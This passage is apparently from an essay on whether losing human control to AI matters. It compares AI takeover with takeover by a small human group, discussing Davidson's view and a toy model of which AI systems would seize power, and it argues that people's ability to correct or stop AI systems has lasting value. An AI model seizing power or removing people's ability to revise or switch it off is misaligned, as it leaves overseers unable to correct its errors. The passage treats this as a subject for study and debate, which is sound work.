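Another commenter thinks any arrangement of this kind would be fragile, because AI systems that valued people slightly less would use the resources for something else, and AI systems that valued people slightly more would share actual power with them. If the AI systems had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of withdrawing their support, people would have a 90% chance of keeping it for a century, but only a 37% chance for 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance for 10,000. Bostrom and Nesov are hoping for periods much longer than that.

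Nesov answers that advanced AI systems might prevent their own values from drifting, so that even a slight concern for people would last indefinitely. That is possible, and human rulers have offered no such guarantee. But people would have to trust that it was true, because they could do nothing if it turned out to be false.

### Rule by a few people or by machines

People could also depend on the goodwill of other people. If a small group used AI to take over the world, nearly everyone would lose control, just as they would if the AI took over by itself. But the group could use its power very differently from how the AI would.

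Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he calls the piece a rough research note. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour and can watch them much more closely. He adds that people who seize power are more likely than others to be vengeful or sadistic. He also expects an AI system capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than human rulers, although they could get the same benefit by following AI advice.

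An AI system that takes over isn't a typical one. Suppose we score each possible ruler by how well they would use power, and people's scores are spread evenly from 40 to 60 and AI systems' scores from 20 to 100. The average AI system scores 60 and the average person 50. But if only those who score below 45 would seize power, the AI systems that would do so average 32.5 and the people 42.5.

Davidson thinks this effect is weaker than it looks, because whether an AI system seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects law and human authority. Its developers might fail to teach it that respect but still give it decent aims. He worries more that developers will increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks such as programming. Those systems might learn to value progress and efficiency, and use most of the future for something people would find worthless.

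Others disagree with *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. A commenter on its LessWrong version recalled that several people had considered the question before and decided that rule by humans was probably better on average. Nobody has evidence that could settle this, but the comparison does show that losing control to other humans isn't necessarily mild.

### A life arranged by a system one can't change

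Suppose a system gives Ana everything she wants for the rest of her life and adjusts whenever she changes her mind. It will never fail or turn against her, but she can't alter it, switch it off or leave it. Has she lost anything that matters?

One reason to say yes is that many people want to have done things themselves. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, thinks we share a commitment to humanity's future as a vast project that includes pursuing knowledge, justice and art. On his view, the shape of humanity's history matters as well as how happy people are at each point in it. If the system produced a cure for every disease and a proof of every theorem for Ana's generation, people would have excellent lives but little part in their own history. On Pettit's view, Ana would also lack freedom if the system, or anyone who controlled it, could interfere with her at will.

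One reason to think a partial loss of control would not be bad is that people readily give up control when they trust the result. Few of us want to direct our own surgery, and a pensioner with a good fund manager may be glad never to think about shares. Most people have little influence over history and find meaning in their families and work anyway. A system that gives Ana everything she wants can leave her some theorems if she wants to prove them herself. We may be uneasy only because it is hard to imagine a system that never fails, since anyone who promised Ana one in real life would probably be wrong or lying.

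That suspicion suggests control matters mainly because it lets people correct errors. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could choose a future that looked ideal at the time but was badly flawed. Since we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, he thinks we should preserve and improve our ability to recognise value and steer towards it. Ord focuses on humanity for a similar reason. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* points out that he doesn't think only humans count.

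An invented example shows when this argument works. Suppose there is a 70% chance that people's present ideals are sound, and a system would lock in those ideals forever. Without the system, each generation with unsound ideals has a 20% chance of correcting them, and each generation with sound ideals has a 5% chance of abandoning them. In the long run, people who keep control have sound ideals 80% of the time, which is better than 70%. But if each generation with sound ideals has a 10% chance of abandoning them, the long-run figure is only 67%, and letting the system lock in their present ideals would be better.

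Human control helps correct errors only to the extent that people can learn from their mistakes. Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI system could be a grave mistake. If such a system noticed moral errors better than people do, the error-correction argument would favour giving it a large role. But people would still need a way to correct the system, at least until they had very good evidence that it didn't need correcting.

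We could test whether Ana values control for its own sake by asking if she would accept a slightly worse life in exchange for a switch that let her change the system, even if she were certain she would never have a practical reason to use it. If she wouldn't, she wants control only as protection. Reasonable people would probably disagree about this trade, and neither answer seems mistaken. But with any system people are likely to build, Ana can't be certain she will never need the switch, so she has a strong reason to want it either way.

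This also changes which partial losses we should worry about most. Suppose people in one future keep 60% of the world's resources but cannot change the AI systems that run everything else. In another, they keep only 1% but can reliably stop those systems and revise their aims. On the proportional view, applied to resources alone, the first future is much better. Someone who cares about correcting errors might choose the second, because people could use their remaining control to take back more if they discovered a mistake.
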